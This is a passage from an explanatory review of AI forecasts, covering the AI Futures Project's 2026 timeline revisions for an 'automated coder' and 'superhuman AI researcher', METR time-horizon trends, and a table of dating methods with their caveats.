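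Fixed lists of questions, such as the 2016 milestones, avoid much of this problem because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. But a fixed list can still exaggerate the amount of evidence. The misses on MATH, FrontierMath and the Olympiad all involve mathematics, so a single improvement in mathematical reasoning could explain several of them.

### The AI Futures Project's revised dates

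The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 and beyond cannot be checked yet. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Progress was therefore slower overall than the scenario had predicted, but faster than most forecasters had expected. The scenario did underestimate revenue. Todd notes that its figure for the largest AI company in September 2026 was $38 billion a year, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

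The group's dates moved several times during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system that a company would keep using for programming even if the alternative were to lose all its human software engineers. In response to the trend, Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by a new model. That judgement removed 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3) and accounted for about six months of the change in his median date.

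By August the group wanted other evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. So they added trends in AI companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers, and their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" much earlier. This is the stage at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform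 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic was the main reason. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the exact estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, and METR guessed that AI might account for 80% of the extra speed. These figures roughly reproduce the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

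Different assumptions about the difficulty of test questions changed METR's 1.9 to values between 1.1 and 2.9. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between 1.08 (hardly any speed-up) and 2.5.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the recent pace into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
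| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report from using AI | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in how much each point on a capability index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data about the same company. The last method's February date also depends on rare runs of a model that had badly underestimated the speed-up. Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date became later.

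The earliest test of these forecasts will come in February 2027, but it may be hard to score. The milestone depends on what a company would prefer to do with its staff, which outsiders may not know, unlike the result of a chess match.
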